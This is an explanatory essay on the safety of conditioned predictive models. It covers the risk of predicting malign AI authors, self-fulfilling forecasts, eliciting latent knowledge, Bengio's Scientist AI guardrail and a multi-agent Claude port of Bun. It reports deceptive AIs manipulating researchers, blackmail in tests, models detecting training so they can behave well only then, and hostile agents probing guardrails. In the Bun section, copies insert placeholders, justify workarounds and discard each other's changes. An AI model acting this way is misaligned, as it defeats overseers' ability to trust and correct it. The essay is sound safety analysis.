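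## What happens when a conditioned model is asked to exceed human ability?

Even if training produces a model that really does predict text under a condition, developers still have to decide how much to ask of it. A health ministry that prompts it for a competent report on flour is asking for something people write every year. But if the ministry asks for a better report than any institute has ever produced, the model has to predict what the most likely source of such a report would write. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a major danger of conditioning, because that source may be an AI, and the AI may be malign.

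In chess, for example, an exceptionally strong game in 1990 most likely came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. A good predictor should therefore continue the 1990 game with a human's moves and the 2022 game with a program's moves. The same change could happen in any field where AI overtakes people.

A chess program is harmless, but a model asked for a breakthrough in AI safety might predict a deceptive system that publishes research to manipulate its readers. This would matter even if the predictor weren't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a human researcher who was doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write. The model could make this prediction even if its training data included no text by such a system, because it only has to assign some probability to one existing.

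### AI authors in the training data

Hubinger and colleagues saw an early sign of the problem when they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "The future of AI". The model wrote a bland article and attributed it to an AI writer at the end. When they asked for the author at the start of the article, it answered "Sophia". This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to describe itself as an AI.

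Models now have far more AI text to learn from. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a detector on 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026. The detector found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them, and in over a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a higher figure from the firm Graphite, which looked only at articles and listicles. By Graphite's count, about half of new articles since early 2025 were written mainly by AI, and the share has stopped growing.

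Neither count is exact. The detector that Bestvater and colleagues used also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and many texts now have both human and AI authors. But the shares are large enough to affect a model's estimate of who wrote a document. Suppose that AI wrote 10% of all documents, and that one human document in 1,000 meets a very high standard. If AI documents meet it equally often, a document that meets it has a 10% chance of being AI-written, but the chance rises to 92% if one AI document in ten meets it.

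### How unlikely can a safe request be?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that if a request is improbable enough, the model will attribute the result to a malign AI. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the existence of a malign system that could fake any observation. This system would know what developers were going to ask for and would arrange the world to match, however unlikely the request.

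Let m be the probability of the malign system, s the probability that it would fulfil the request, and h the probability that people would. The malign system's share of the explanation is then about

ms / (ms + h).

The middle column below uses the argument's assumption that s = 1. The last column is for a system that would produce the requested observation only one time in 1,000.

| Chance that people would fulfil the request | Malign system's share if it always would | Malign system's share if it would 1 time in 1,000 |
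|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 9% |

So the conclusion depends heavily on how well the malign system could anticipate the request. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the limit falls accordingly if the system is less likely to match the observations. A real system might not be able to predict what one developer plans to type, or its goals might not depend on it.

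The calculation also leaves out other explanations. The model could infer that it is predicting a world where research in the field is further along. If it assigned that a probability of 1 in 1,000, the malign system's share could never exceed about 9%, however improbable the request. A document presented as a solution to a famous problem might also be fiction, or a prompt that someone wrote to get a solution out of a language model. The output would then probably be useless, which is a much smaller problem than manipulation. Extra observations can help rule out fiction, but each one makes the whole condition less likely and so brings it closer to the limit.

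Another difficulty is that the relevant probabilities are the model's own estimates, which developers may not know. Hubinger and colleagues note that uncertainty about what other laboratories are building could make the model's estimate of m quite high. News of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face would presumably raise it too. Without some remedy, conditioning would then be safe mainly in worlds where malign AI was already unlikely, and would do little to reduce the overall risk.

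### Predicting a world with fewer or safer AIs

One remedy is to describe a world in which AI progress is slower and people have more time to do research. The prompt could include news that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or that investment in AI has collapsed. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war that some AI safety researchers survive. The developer doesn't want any of these events to happen, but could use the research that the model predicts people would write after them.

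To see why this might help, suppose people have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the work within a year, but a 1 in 10 chance if they have 30 years without advanced AI. Suppose also that the model assigns a probability of 1 in 100 to a disaster that would provide those 30 years. The probability that the disaster happens and people then produce the work is 1 in 1,000, so with m = 1 in 10,000 and s = 1, the malign system's share falls from 99% to 9%. That is still far too high if, as Hubinger and colleagues assume for safety, just reading the malign system's output could be fatal.

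News about the future can't rule out a malign system that already exists, because that system could have faked the news. The model may also assign the disaster a much lower probability than the developer does. Asking about the near future leaves people less time to build a dangerous AI, but also less time to do the work.

Developers could instead accept that the model will predict an AI and try to make that AI a good one. For example, they could write a prompt in which all the major laboratories have adopted a method of building AI that the developers consider safe. Tice and colleagues similarly tried to provide better AI characters during pretraining, but here the condition has to cover AIs more capable than people. The developers therefore need a good idea of how to align such systems, and if they had one, they could try building the system directly. The prompt could at least describe better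 coordination and testing than the real world has. If the model assigns a high probability to the method failing, though, it will infer that the laboratories made a mistake or that someone manipulated them. Hubinger and colleagues think the approach is more useful as a backup, in case an attempt to exclude AIs fails.

They also consider requiring outputs that a computer can verify, such as formal proofs. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it. But developers know how to verify very little of what they want from AI this way, and the checker itself may have flaws.

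### Training on text that people wrote

Developers can also train a model only on text written before a certain date and ask it only about the period between then and the present. Its estimate of m should then reflect how likely a superintelligent AI seemed at that date.

Researchers have built models of this kind for historical work. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe one, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913*. It has 7.24 billion parameters, and they trained it on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. They report reasonable performance on language understanding. When training it as an assistant, they used only words found in historical documents. They also wrote a test with 2,344 events to measure the model's knowledge and check whether it keeps to its cutoff. Other projects have used later cutoffs, such as ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to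 2024.

These models show that the method is practical but has drawbacks. TypewriterLM was trained on about a tenth as much text as Tice and colleagues' models of similar size. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, reviews evidence that language models get worse on text from after their training period and that making them larger doesn't fix this. A cutoff in late 2022 would lose much less than one in 1913 and still exclude most chatbot writing. But a health ministry that used such a model in 2026 would get a report that left out four years of studies, and the gap would grow every year.

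Training a model on recent data and then asking it about a different past does not easily avoid this problem. Newspapers from 2022 show that there was no nuclear war in 2020, so a model trained on them may treat a prompt that describes one as fiction or as a sign of manipulation.

A filter could allow recent data but remove what AIs wrote. The model might then learn that AIs exist but that their writing never appears in its data. In one of their experiments, Tice and colleagues instead removed discussion of AI. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) suggests that a filter for AI writing could be fairly accurate. In a test on 1,000 news articles and op-eds from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95.2% of those that the detector Pangram had labelled as AI-written, and 1.8% of those it had labelled as human-written. These figures measure agreement with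 Pangram, which can also be wrong.

If a filter did this well on a collection that was 10% AI text, about 0.5% of what remained would still be by AI. In the earlier example, the chance that an AI wrote a very high-quality document would fall from 92% to 35%. The fall would be smaller if the best AI writing were also the hardest to detect. Any AI text that gets through contradicts the rule the developer wants the model to learn, which is never to predict text by an AI.

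Hubinger and colleagues raise two further objections to filtering. Nobody knows how to control what a model infers about how developers collected its data, and a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. A milder version of the second problem already exists, because people can put an AI's ideas into their own words.

A more modest option is to label the training data by source and ask for text from a source where AI writing is rare. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on about 1% of .gov and .edu pages, compared with roughly 9% of .com pages. If the training data included web addresses, a ministry could ask for a page from a government site, and the model would be much more likely to predict a human author. That likelihood would still fall as the ministry asked for more exceptional work.

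### Asking for less, and the human ceiling

The simplest remedy is to ask for less impressive work. A developer could write a series of prompts that describe increasingly impressive work, measure the quality of the results, and stop when it no longer improves. Describing work beyond the model's ability makes the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the result. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise against asking for a full solution to AI alignment until a model can produce one.

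Conditioning Predictive Models argues that even perfect conditioning has a ceiling, at about what some group of highly capable people could accomplish under ideal conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Above that level, almost any explanation of how the work came to exist involves an AI. The paper accepts that conditioning therefore can't keep models safe at every level of ability. The hope is that work from models below the ceiling will help people align the models above it.

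Leike and colleagues expected imitation to have a similar limit, since a perfect imitator is only as good as its source, except that it is faster and more consistent. Speed and consistency could still be valuable. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that produces the work one researcher would do over a long series of their best days, always well rested and in a good mood.

Computer chess is clearly above the ceiling, at least at normal playing speeds. Programs reached that level by searching far more positions than a person can consider, and a model that predicts only people's moves would not get there. A new theorem or drug is harder to classify. Even if no expert has found it, a well-funded team might have done so with five more years, so beating today's experts doesn't prove that a result is above the ceiling. METR's time horizons don't settle this either, because they compare models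 with people who can do the same tasks.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger judged that people could still read and understand what models were doing. That suggests people could have done most of the models' work themselves, though they can sometimes check a result they couldn't have produced, and models have improved a lot since then.

However, a model may predict an AI's work even when the request is within human ability, because a human may no longer be the more likely author of some ordinary work. If AI writes most of the new code at the largest AI companies, as those companies report, then a model asked to predict a routine change to one of their programs should assign a higher probability to an AI author than to a human one. Hubinger and colleagues worried most about requests for extraordinary work, but where AI does most of the work, even a modest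 request may need a condition that specifies a human author.

### Predictions that affect what they predict

A predictive model can also cause problems without predicting a malign AI, because people act on predictions. If a trusted model forecasts that a share price will fall, investors may sell and make the forecast come true. Even investors who want the price to rise have a reason to sell when they see the forecast.

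Suppose a bank will fail with probability 99% if the model forecasts a failure, because customers will withdraw their money, and with probability 10% otherwise. Forecasts of 99% and 10% would both be accurate. If the model chooses the forecast it expects to score better, it will choose 99%, because a 99% chance of failure leaves less uncertainty about the outcome than a 10% chance. The model would then have caused a bank run by making an honest forecast.

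Ordinary training doesn't reward this behaviour, since a model's predictions can't change text that people have already written. But for the same reason, it doesn't teach the model to ignore its influence, so its behaviour once people start using its predictions depends on how it generalises. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model might favour highly predictable worlds, which may not be good. If people reject forecasts that look bad, the model would have an incentive to find predictable futures that only look good.

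Developers could ask the model to predict what would happen if nobody read its prediction. To make this plausible, people could commit in advance to discarding the model's output whenever a random number generator gave a certain result, and the prompt could then state that it had. But a malign AI that had hacked the generator would also explain the result. And if other AIs were forecasting this model's output, and people acted on their forecasts, its prediction could still have an effect. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the condition probably has to exclude all powerful AIs, including well-behaved ones.

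Limiting the model to questions about the past would help, because a prediction can't change what has already happened. But a model whose predictions take its own existence into account might still assign more probability to histories that lead to its creation.

They suggest a test for such behaviour. Researchers would ask a model which experiment they will run next and what the result will be, once after telling it that they will try to follow its answer and once after telling it that they will ignore it. If the model predicts simpler experiments in the first case, it may be choosing futures that are easier to forecast.

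### Doubts about where the data came from

The last major problem Hubinger and colleagues describe is that a model might infer that its training data came from a simulation. A future AI could run many simulations of the model to influence it. If the model assigned a high probability to being in one of them, its best prediction might be that the AI running the simulation was about to change something, and that AI could choose the change to suit its own purposes.

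No prompt can rule out a simulation, because a simulation could contain the same prompt. Excluding AI text or using older data wouldn't help either. The probability the model assigns to being in a simulation therefore sets a second limit on how unlikely a request can safely be. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model that considers only the physical process that collected its data. They think developers would need to examine a model's internals to be confident that it does this.

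In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, an early draft that has not been peer reviewed, Cohen argues that a good predictor would give such explanations very little weight. He is answering Paul Christiano's argument, in which intelligent beings in another universe broadcast data, hoping to influence whoever is trying to predict it, and choose the data from worlds that are important and easy to influence. Cohen replies that a predictor could explain the same data more simply by keeping the rule for choosing worlds and leaving out the beings. Any explanation also has to specify where in a world the data came from, and adding the beings doesn't make that easier.

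This is a good reply to Christiano's version. It is less decisive against simulators in our own future, who would already know which data they wanted to copy. But the ordinary explanation, that people wrote the text and a company collected it, is still simpler.

### Do real models reason this way?

Cohen also gives a more general reason to doubt that imitating people could be catastrophic. No human has ever taken over the world, so a model that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. He considers a model that comes to treat its own recent actions as part of a story about a superintelligence. Humans produced the data, he says, so a good predictor would have no reason to predict from the story instead. Even if it did, it would be imitating a human author, who could describe a takeover but wouldn't know how to carry one out.

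His argument assumes that the training data came from people. That assumption is weaker for models trained on today's web, where AIs wrote some of the text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises a different objection to imitation, that people have goals and aren't always benign. A model may infer that a certain kind of person would have a certain goal and write accordingly, and it may be able to act faster and on a larger scale than that person could. So even limiting a model to human authors wouldn't guarantee good behaviour.

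Some of the more exotic worries come from theories about ideal predictors. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) acknowledges that its negative results about imitation concern Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours simple ones. No real system works this way. The paper argues that if extremely careful reasoning leads to trouble, developers should be wary as real systems reason more carefully. This is a reason to watch for the problem in future models, but it isn't evidence that current models have it.

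The limited direct evidence suggests that models draw some of these inferences badly. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, but it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted reports of snow in New York in July.

Recent models are much better at recognising AI text, but they may not use dates in the way the chess example requires. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, and the models' judgments about who had written them stayed the same. If the models had reasoned as in the chess example, a later date should have made an AI author seem somewhat more likely. The result doesn't support the idea that current models take dates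 into account, though the writing style may have been such strong evidence that the date hardly mattered, and classifying a document isn't the same task as continuing it.

Hubinger still defends a version of the concern in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He gives a 1% to 5% chance that pretraining alone will produce a catastrophically misaligned model, down from 5% to 10% in early 2024. He is more worried about reinforcement learning. A weak model can portray an AI from fiction but can't imitate a real superintelligence well, so training is unlikely to select a superintelligent persona. As models improve, imitating a real superintelligence could earn more reward, and training might select a misaligned one.

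He thinks that much of the misbehaviour seen so far, such as blackmail in tests, comes from personas based on fiction, which are easy to recognise. A persona based on the model's best guess about a real superintelligence could be much better at hiding its aims.

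## Can a model be asked what is true, not what people would write?

Having a model predict a better author doesn't help when even the best authors are wrong. If every careful institute has misread the same study of folic acid, a model that accurately predicts what institutes write will repeat the mistake, even if it has learned enough from other data to correct it. A health ministry would rather ask the model whether the institutes' claim is true.

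### What the camera can't show

The diamond and camera example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center. In the full version, an AI operates the vault. A predictor takes the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system looks for a sequence whose predicted images people would approve of. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the system might choose one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera.

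To predict the images correctly in such a case, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. Christiano and colleagues want to get that information out. The obvious method is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers honestly about harder ones.

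At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from watching the video. The two agree on every scene that people judge correctly, but only the translator would report tampering that people can't see. If people mislabelled 2% of the training scenes, the simulator could match every label and the translator only 98% of them, so training would favour the simulator.

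A language model is limited to text in the same way that the vault's predictor is limited to images. A prompt is an observation conditional, so it can't specify that a page's claims are true. Training on human ratings doesn't remove the limit, because a model can earn high ratings by predicting what the raters believe.

### Separating claims from facts

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero, and several co-authors proposed a possible way around this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would explain data and give probabilities for statements about the world, without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail and gives a formal argument for its safety.

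The first step, contextualization, rewrites the training data. Most sentences become records that someone said something, such as "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" followed by the claim. The record is true even when the claim is false. The claim becomes a latent variable, a statement whose truth the model doesn't observe and has to estimate. Only direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts.

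Suppose that, before seeing any documents, there is a 5% chance that adding folic acid to flour is harmful, and a millers' association calls it harmful in 90% of its documents whether it is or not. A model that predicts text should give a 90% chance that the association's next document will call it harmful. But these documents are no evidence either way, so the probability of harm stays at 5%. Now suppose a health institute also calls it harmful, and would do so 80% of the time if that were true and 2% of the time if it were false. The probability of harm then rises to 68%.

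The part of the system that gives these probabilities is the Predictor, Q. For a statement y in context x, it estimates

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n),

where D_n is the set of n rewritten records and P₀ is a prior, meant to be neutral, that might for instance favour causal explanations with short descriptions. The Predictor can answer directly or with help from a second model, the Explainer. The Explainer proposes other statements that bear on the question, such as whether a study was randomised. The Predictor gives these statements probabilities, and the system averages over several sets of them. People can read the proposed statements as an explanation of the answer.

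When a record reports a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. This gives the Predictor practice at factual questions even in subjects where nearly all the data is opinion. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to become central to the model's explanations because a single fact can explain what many people wrote, but they present this as an assumption to test.

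They also specify what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Their design doesn't begin with a pretrained language model, because the Predictor needs rewritten data from the start. It therefore loses the main economic advantage of conditioning, that developers already have the model they need.

### Training that ignores consequences

Training minimises a loss J(Q) that is zero only when the Predictor matches P_n on every question. Training must not reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out choosing the saved version whose forecasts were most accurate after release, since a model can score well on that measure by making its forecasts come true. Developers may add later observations to the data for a future model.

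Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing an answer, but training gives it no incentive to favor one effect over another. In their formal version, future events are shuffled in ways that leave the past and the prior unchanged, and training should treat a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike.

In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the Predictor's forecasts. A Predictor with this symmetry couldn't steer the number to +5 from both above and below, because the mirror image of that behaviour would steer it to −5. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image, so the protection is incomplete. The exact posterior P_n has the symmetry, but a partly trained Predictor almost certainly won't, so the requirement applies only to the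 training process.

### A bound on harm from an agent

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the system as a guardrail for other AIs. An agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm, and separate code blocks the action if the risk is too high. For example, if the agent proposed ordering folic acid for ten mills, the Predictor could estimate the probability that the order would lead to a dangerous dose.

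*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives a mathematical basis for such a check. Suppose there is a set of theories about the world, one of which, i*, is true. After observations Z, theory i has probability P(i | Z) and predicts that the action will cause harm with probability hᵢ. Then for any δ above zero, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step:

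true probability of harm ≤ maxᵢ [P(i | Z) hᵢ] / (δ P(i*)),

where P(i*) is the true theory's probability before any observations.

The proof uses the fact that if the data Z come from the true theory i*, the chance that the probability of i* ever falls below δ times its starting value, P(i*), is at most δ. If it doesn't fall that low, P(i* | Z) is at least δP(i*), so P(i* | Z) times the true probability of harm, divided by δP(i*), is at least the true probability of harm. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the bound multiplies each theory's probability given Z by the probability of harm under that theory, and uses the largest product.

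This makes the check very cautious. Suppose the true theory started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%, so the divisor is 1 in 100,000. If a theory with a probability of 1 in a million predicts certain harm, the bound is 10%. To guarantee a risk of at most 1%, the guardrail would have to block an action whenever any theory with a probability above 1 in 10 million predicts that it is certain to cause harm. In a complicated world, it might block almost every useful action.

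A related result lets the guardrail ignore theories below a cutoff. If the cutoff is less than δP(i*), the true theory stays under consideration with probability at least 1 − δ. Both results assume that the true theory is in the set and that the guardrail has exact posterior probabilities. Calculating the bound also requires a value for P(i*).

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Real training will produce an imperfect Predictor, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to be dangerous. They measure risk by the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. Their main theorem is

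P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

The Predictors that random initialisation could produce can be grouped by their loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

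The theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions, so the safety argument depends on R and C being small. Neither can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires a guardrail to miss the danger 100 times per user, or 10,000 times in total. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

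They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one flaw could cause all 10,000 mistakes, just as one misleading study can fool every copy of a model. If one Predictor in a million had such a flaw, R would be at least about one in a million. Bengio and colleagues reply that broad errors usually raise the loss, especially because training must include questions about safety. They acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the loss.

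The argument that C is small is that training never rewards harmful consequences, so it doesn't directly select for dangerous Predictors. This is plausible, but training could still favor them by accident, and the argument doesn't establish how strongly. One proposed test is to search for dangerous Predictors among trained models with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that C is small, but the claim would remain unproven if the search found none.

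Even the exact posterior might not be safe enough over a long period. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects added up, the odds of harm would be about 148 times as high. A guardrail with a limit of 0.1 per answer would still have allowed every answer. The argument therefore has to assume separately that the total effect stays within the limit.

### What LawZero has tested

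The 2026 paper reports no experiments, but LawZero has published one on ordinary language models. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence in a passage, either by switching off some of the activity, as in the training technique dropout, or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, easily identified it, often with perfect accuracy.

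With examples in the prompt, the models could also learn to distinguish dropout from noise. One of them, Qwen3-32B, could do this to some extent without examples, and did better when the disturbance was stronger. Developers have used dropout in training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so a model might recognise training without any clue in the text. That would make it easier for a deceptive model to behave well only during training. The experiment is evidence of a problem that Scientist AI is meant to avoid, but it doesn't test the proposed solution.

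Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Their first use would be as a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio hopes a demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

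### When answers lead to actions

A predictor can have large effects without acting directly. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers an AI that can affect the world only through its answers, and warns that the AI might still persuade people to give it more control. One remedy it proposes is to restrict the AI to a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. That would suit a yes-or-no guardrail better than a system meant to suggest new theories.

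Bengio and colleagues reply that a Predictor trained without regard to consequences has no incentive to manipulate anyone. If the larger system needs to act, they would put its goals in separate code that people can audit. The same code would handle self-fulfilling predictions. If more than one forecast would come true once published, as in the bank example, a written rule could choose the one that leads to the least harm. They accept that the whole system may then be an agent, but its goals would be explicit. Their safety argument covers only the Predictor, and the safety of agents built on it still needs research.

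Another objection is that the guardrail may be too weak or unnecessary. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. It also questions why anyone would use the untrusted AI if the filter were equally capable. Bengio agrees that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Companies are building agents anyway, so a trustworthy check would still be useful, but it could cost as much as another leading model.

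Exact Bayesian inference is also infeasible for any realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues respond that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation, and that until then the guardrail should use wide safety margins and withhold answers when it is uncertain. They add that too little computation causes errors but doesn't give the Predictor an incentive to influence the world.

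That reply is stronger for a Predictor that people consult than for one that checks a hostile agent. The accuracy claims allow for rare questions that the Predictor gets confidently wrong, and a hostile agent could search for them. If the guardrail missed one harmful plan in 1,000, and the agent could submit 1,000 different ones, at least one would get through about 63% of the time. The 2026 argument does not cover adversarial questions.

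### Whether the words mean the same thing

Scientist AI also faces the problem of the two reporters. Its answer to "Is folic acid in flour safe?" is useful only if the model's variable for that sentence represents what people mean by it. The variable might instead represent whether a careful expert would call folic acid safe.

Bengio and colleagues argue that it would be hard for a model to keep giving a sentence the wrong meaning, because that meaning has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and the claims of many different people. They expect the intended meaning to be the simplest explanation for all of this. The Explainer also has to put its reasoning into words, and those words affect the prediction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, because a network could still hold information it never expresses in language.

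One proposal is to test whether a model distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X", and whether its answers stay consistent when a question is reworded or translated. These tests would catch a model that repeats common opinion. They might not catch one that simulates a careful expert, because the expert's answers would be consistent too. A better test would use questions that experts confidently got wrong before a later measurement settled them. The training data would have to exclude that measurement and everything written about it.

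## Can one system use both approaches?

Most systems that divide work among AI agents, including Anthropic's research system, already use both approaches. In a much larger project in May 2026, copies of Claude with prompts for different roles translated an entire program from one programming language to another.

### Rewriting Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his own work with his employer's product.

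The original had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote a change, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

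| Part of the work | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| Rules for translating Zig into Rust | Reviewing copies of Claude, and Sumner |
| Each change to the code | Two reviewing copies |
| Each of about 100 packages | The Rust compiler, which at one point reported about 16,000 errors |
| The whole program | Bun's existing tests, with over a million separate checks on each platform listed |
| The reviewers' work | Sumner, who also compared much of the old and new code himself |

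The final change added over a million lines, so Sumner mostly supervised the process that produced them. At one point, the copies began putting empty placeholders in place of functions that wouldn't compile, and writing long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. The copies also shared a working folder, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded other copies' unfinished changes, until Sumner banned those commands.

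He merged the new version after every test passed on all six platforms. Users and developers have since found 19 regressions, things that worked before and then broke, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Another came from a number that a copy had left in place with a comment marking it as temporary. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects needed more.

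Willison (2026) found evidence that his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, contained the new version of Bun. This supports Sumner's statement that the port is in everyday use, though it doesn't show how many bugs remain.

The most reliable checks in this project came from the compiler and the tests, not from Claude. Both applied fixed rules, and the tests didn't depend on which language Bun was written in. A health ministry has no comparable check for a report on flour. The port is therefore good evidence that copies of one model can do a very large job when something else can check whether they did it properly, but much weaker evidence that copies can supervise each other.

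### What copies have in common

Conditioning makes the components of a system predictable. Sumner tried his arrangement on three files before using it on all 1,448. What he learned about a few copies of the model was likely to apply to the rest, and changing the prompt for one role could correct every copy in that role. With a mixture of models or people, he would have had to test and correct each one separately.

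Giving the reviewers a separate context removes one source of bias, since Sumner thinks the copy that wrote the code is inclined to get it accepted, as a human author would be. But the reviewers aren't independent of the writer, because they have the same weights, so code that misleads one copy may mislead them all. The regressions from look-alike code fit this explanation, although human reviewers might have missed them too.

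Sumner doesn't report how often both reviewers missed the same bug. Developers could measure this by planting known bugs. If each reviewer misses 20% of them and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if both miss 15%, the second reviewer catches just a quarter of what the first missed, and a third copy may not help much either. A different model, or a separately trained predictor used as a check, would probably help more.

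### Feeding a predictor its own output

Hubinger and colleagues identify a conflict specific to predictive models. Factored cognition depends on using the answers to some questions to answer others. If one predictive model answers all the questions, it will repeatedly be conditioned on its own output, which can undermine the condition that made it safe.

One problem is that each answer can make the situation in the prompt less probable. Suppose people had a 1 in 10 chance of producing each of ten intermediate results, given the ones before. They would produce all ten only once in 10 billion attempts, which could easily be too unlikely to request safely.

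The output may also contain signs that an AI wrote it. Suppose the model initially assigns a 2% probability to the author being an AI, and an AI would be twice as likely as a person to write each passage the model produces. The probability rises to about 40% after five passages and 95% after ten. By then the model would be predicting what an AI would write, even though the prompt specified human researchers.

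The model might even infer that it wrote the text itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that almost any continuation would then be a valid prediction, because the model's own prediction would determine what comes next. They doubt that developers can hide the source of the text, since recognising a model's output is probably easier than producing output that passes as real. They would prefer a model that treats any input as if it had appeared on the internet, but they are unsure whether training will produce one.

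If the condition is meant to select human authors, these problems rule out most factored cognition. Any remaining chain still needs careful conditioning at every call, because trusting its conclusion means trusting whatever reasoner the model predicted at each step.

The conflict mainly affects the proposal to predict people. In the Bun project, copies of Claude spent 11 days reading each other's code and still did useful work. Anthropic trains Claude to act as an AI assistant, so evidence that an AI wrote the code fits the character Claude is already playing. A developer who accepts an AI character avoids the conflict, but then has to rely on that character being a good one.

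Passing less text between calls might also help. In the flour report, a form listing a study's sample size, dose and effect reveals much less about who filled it in than a page of prose.

### Many separate runs

Hubinger and colleagues instead suggest running the model many times in parallel, with none of its earlier output in the prompts. The ministry could have the model assess each of its 400 claims separately and have people combine the results. Every run would start with the same low probability of an AI author. This works for independent questions, or for several attempts at one question, but not for a task where each step needs the previous step's result.

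The risks of the separate runs still add up. If each run has probability p of predicting a malign AI, then n runs will include np bad ones on average. With p = 1 in 1,000, there is a 33% chance of at least one bad run among 400, and a 63% chance among 1,000. A tree with 12 million workspaces would have about 12,000 bad runs on average. Developers therefore need p to be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of runs they plan to make.

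These chances assume that the runs are independent and that p is the same for all of them. The developer's uncertainty may instead be about the prompt. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a prompt is badly chosen and gives a malign AI in 10% of runs, while a well-chosen prompt never does. A thousand runs would still produce one malign AI on average, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of about 100. If people could recognise bad outputs, inspecting 30 runs would expose a bad prompt about 96% of the time.

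The harm one bad run can do depends on how people combine the results. If they take a majority vote on a yes-or-no question, the other runs will outvote the bad one. If they read a thousand proposals and choose the most impressive, they may well choose the one written to manipulate them.

### Amplifying a predictive model

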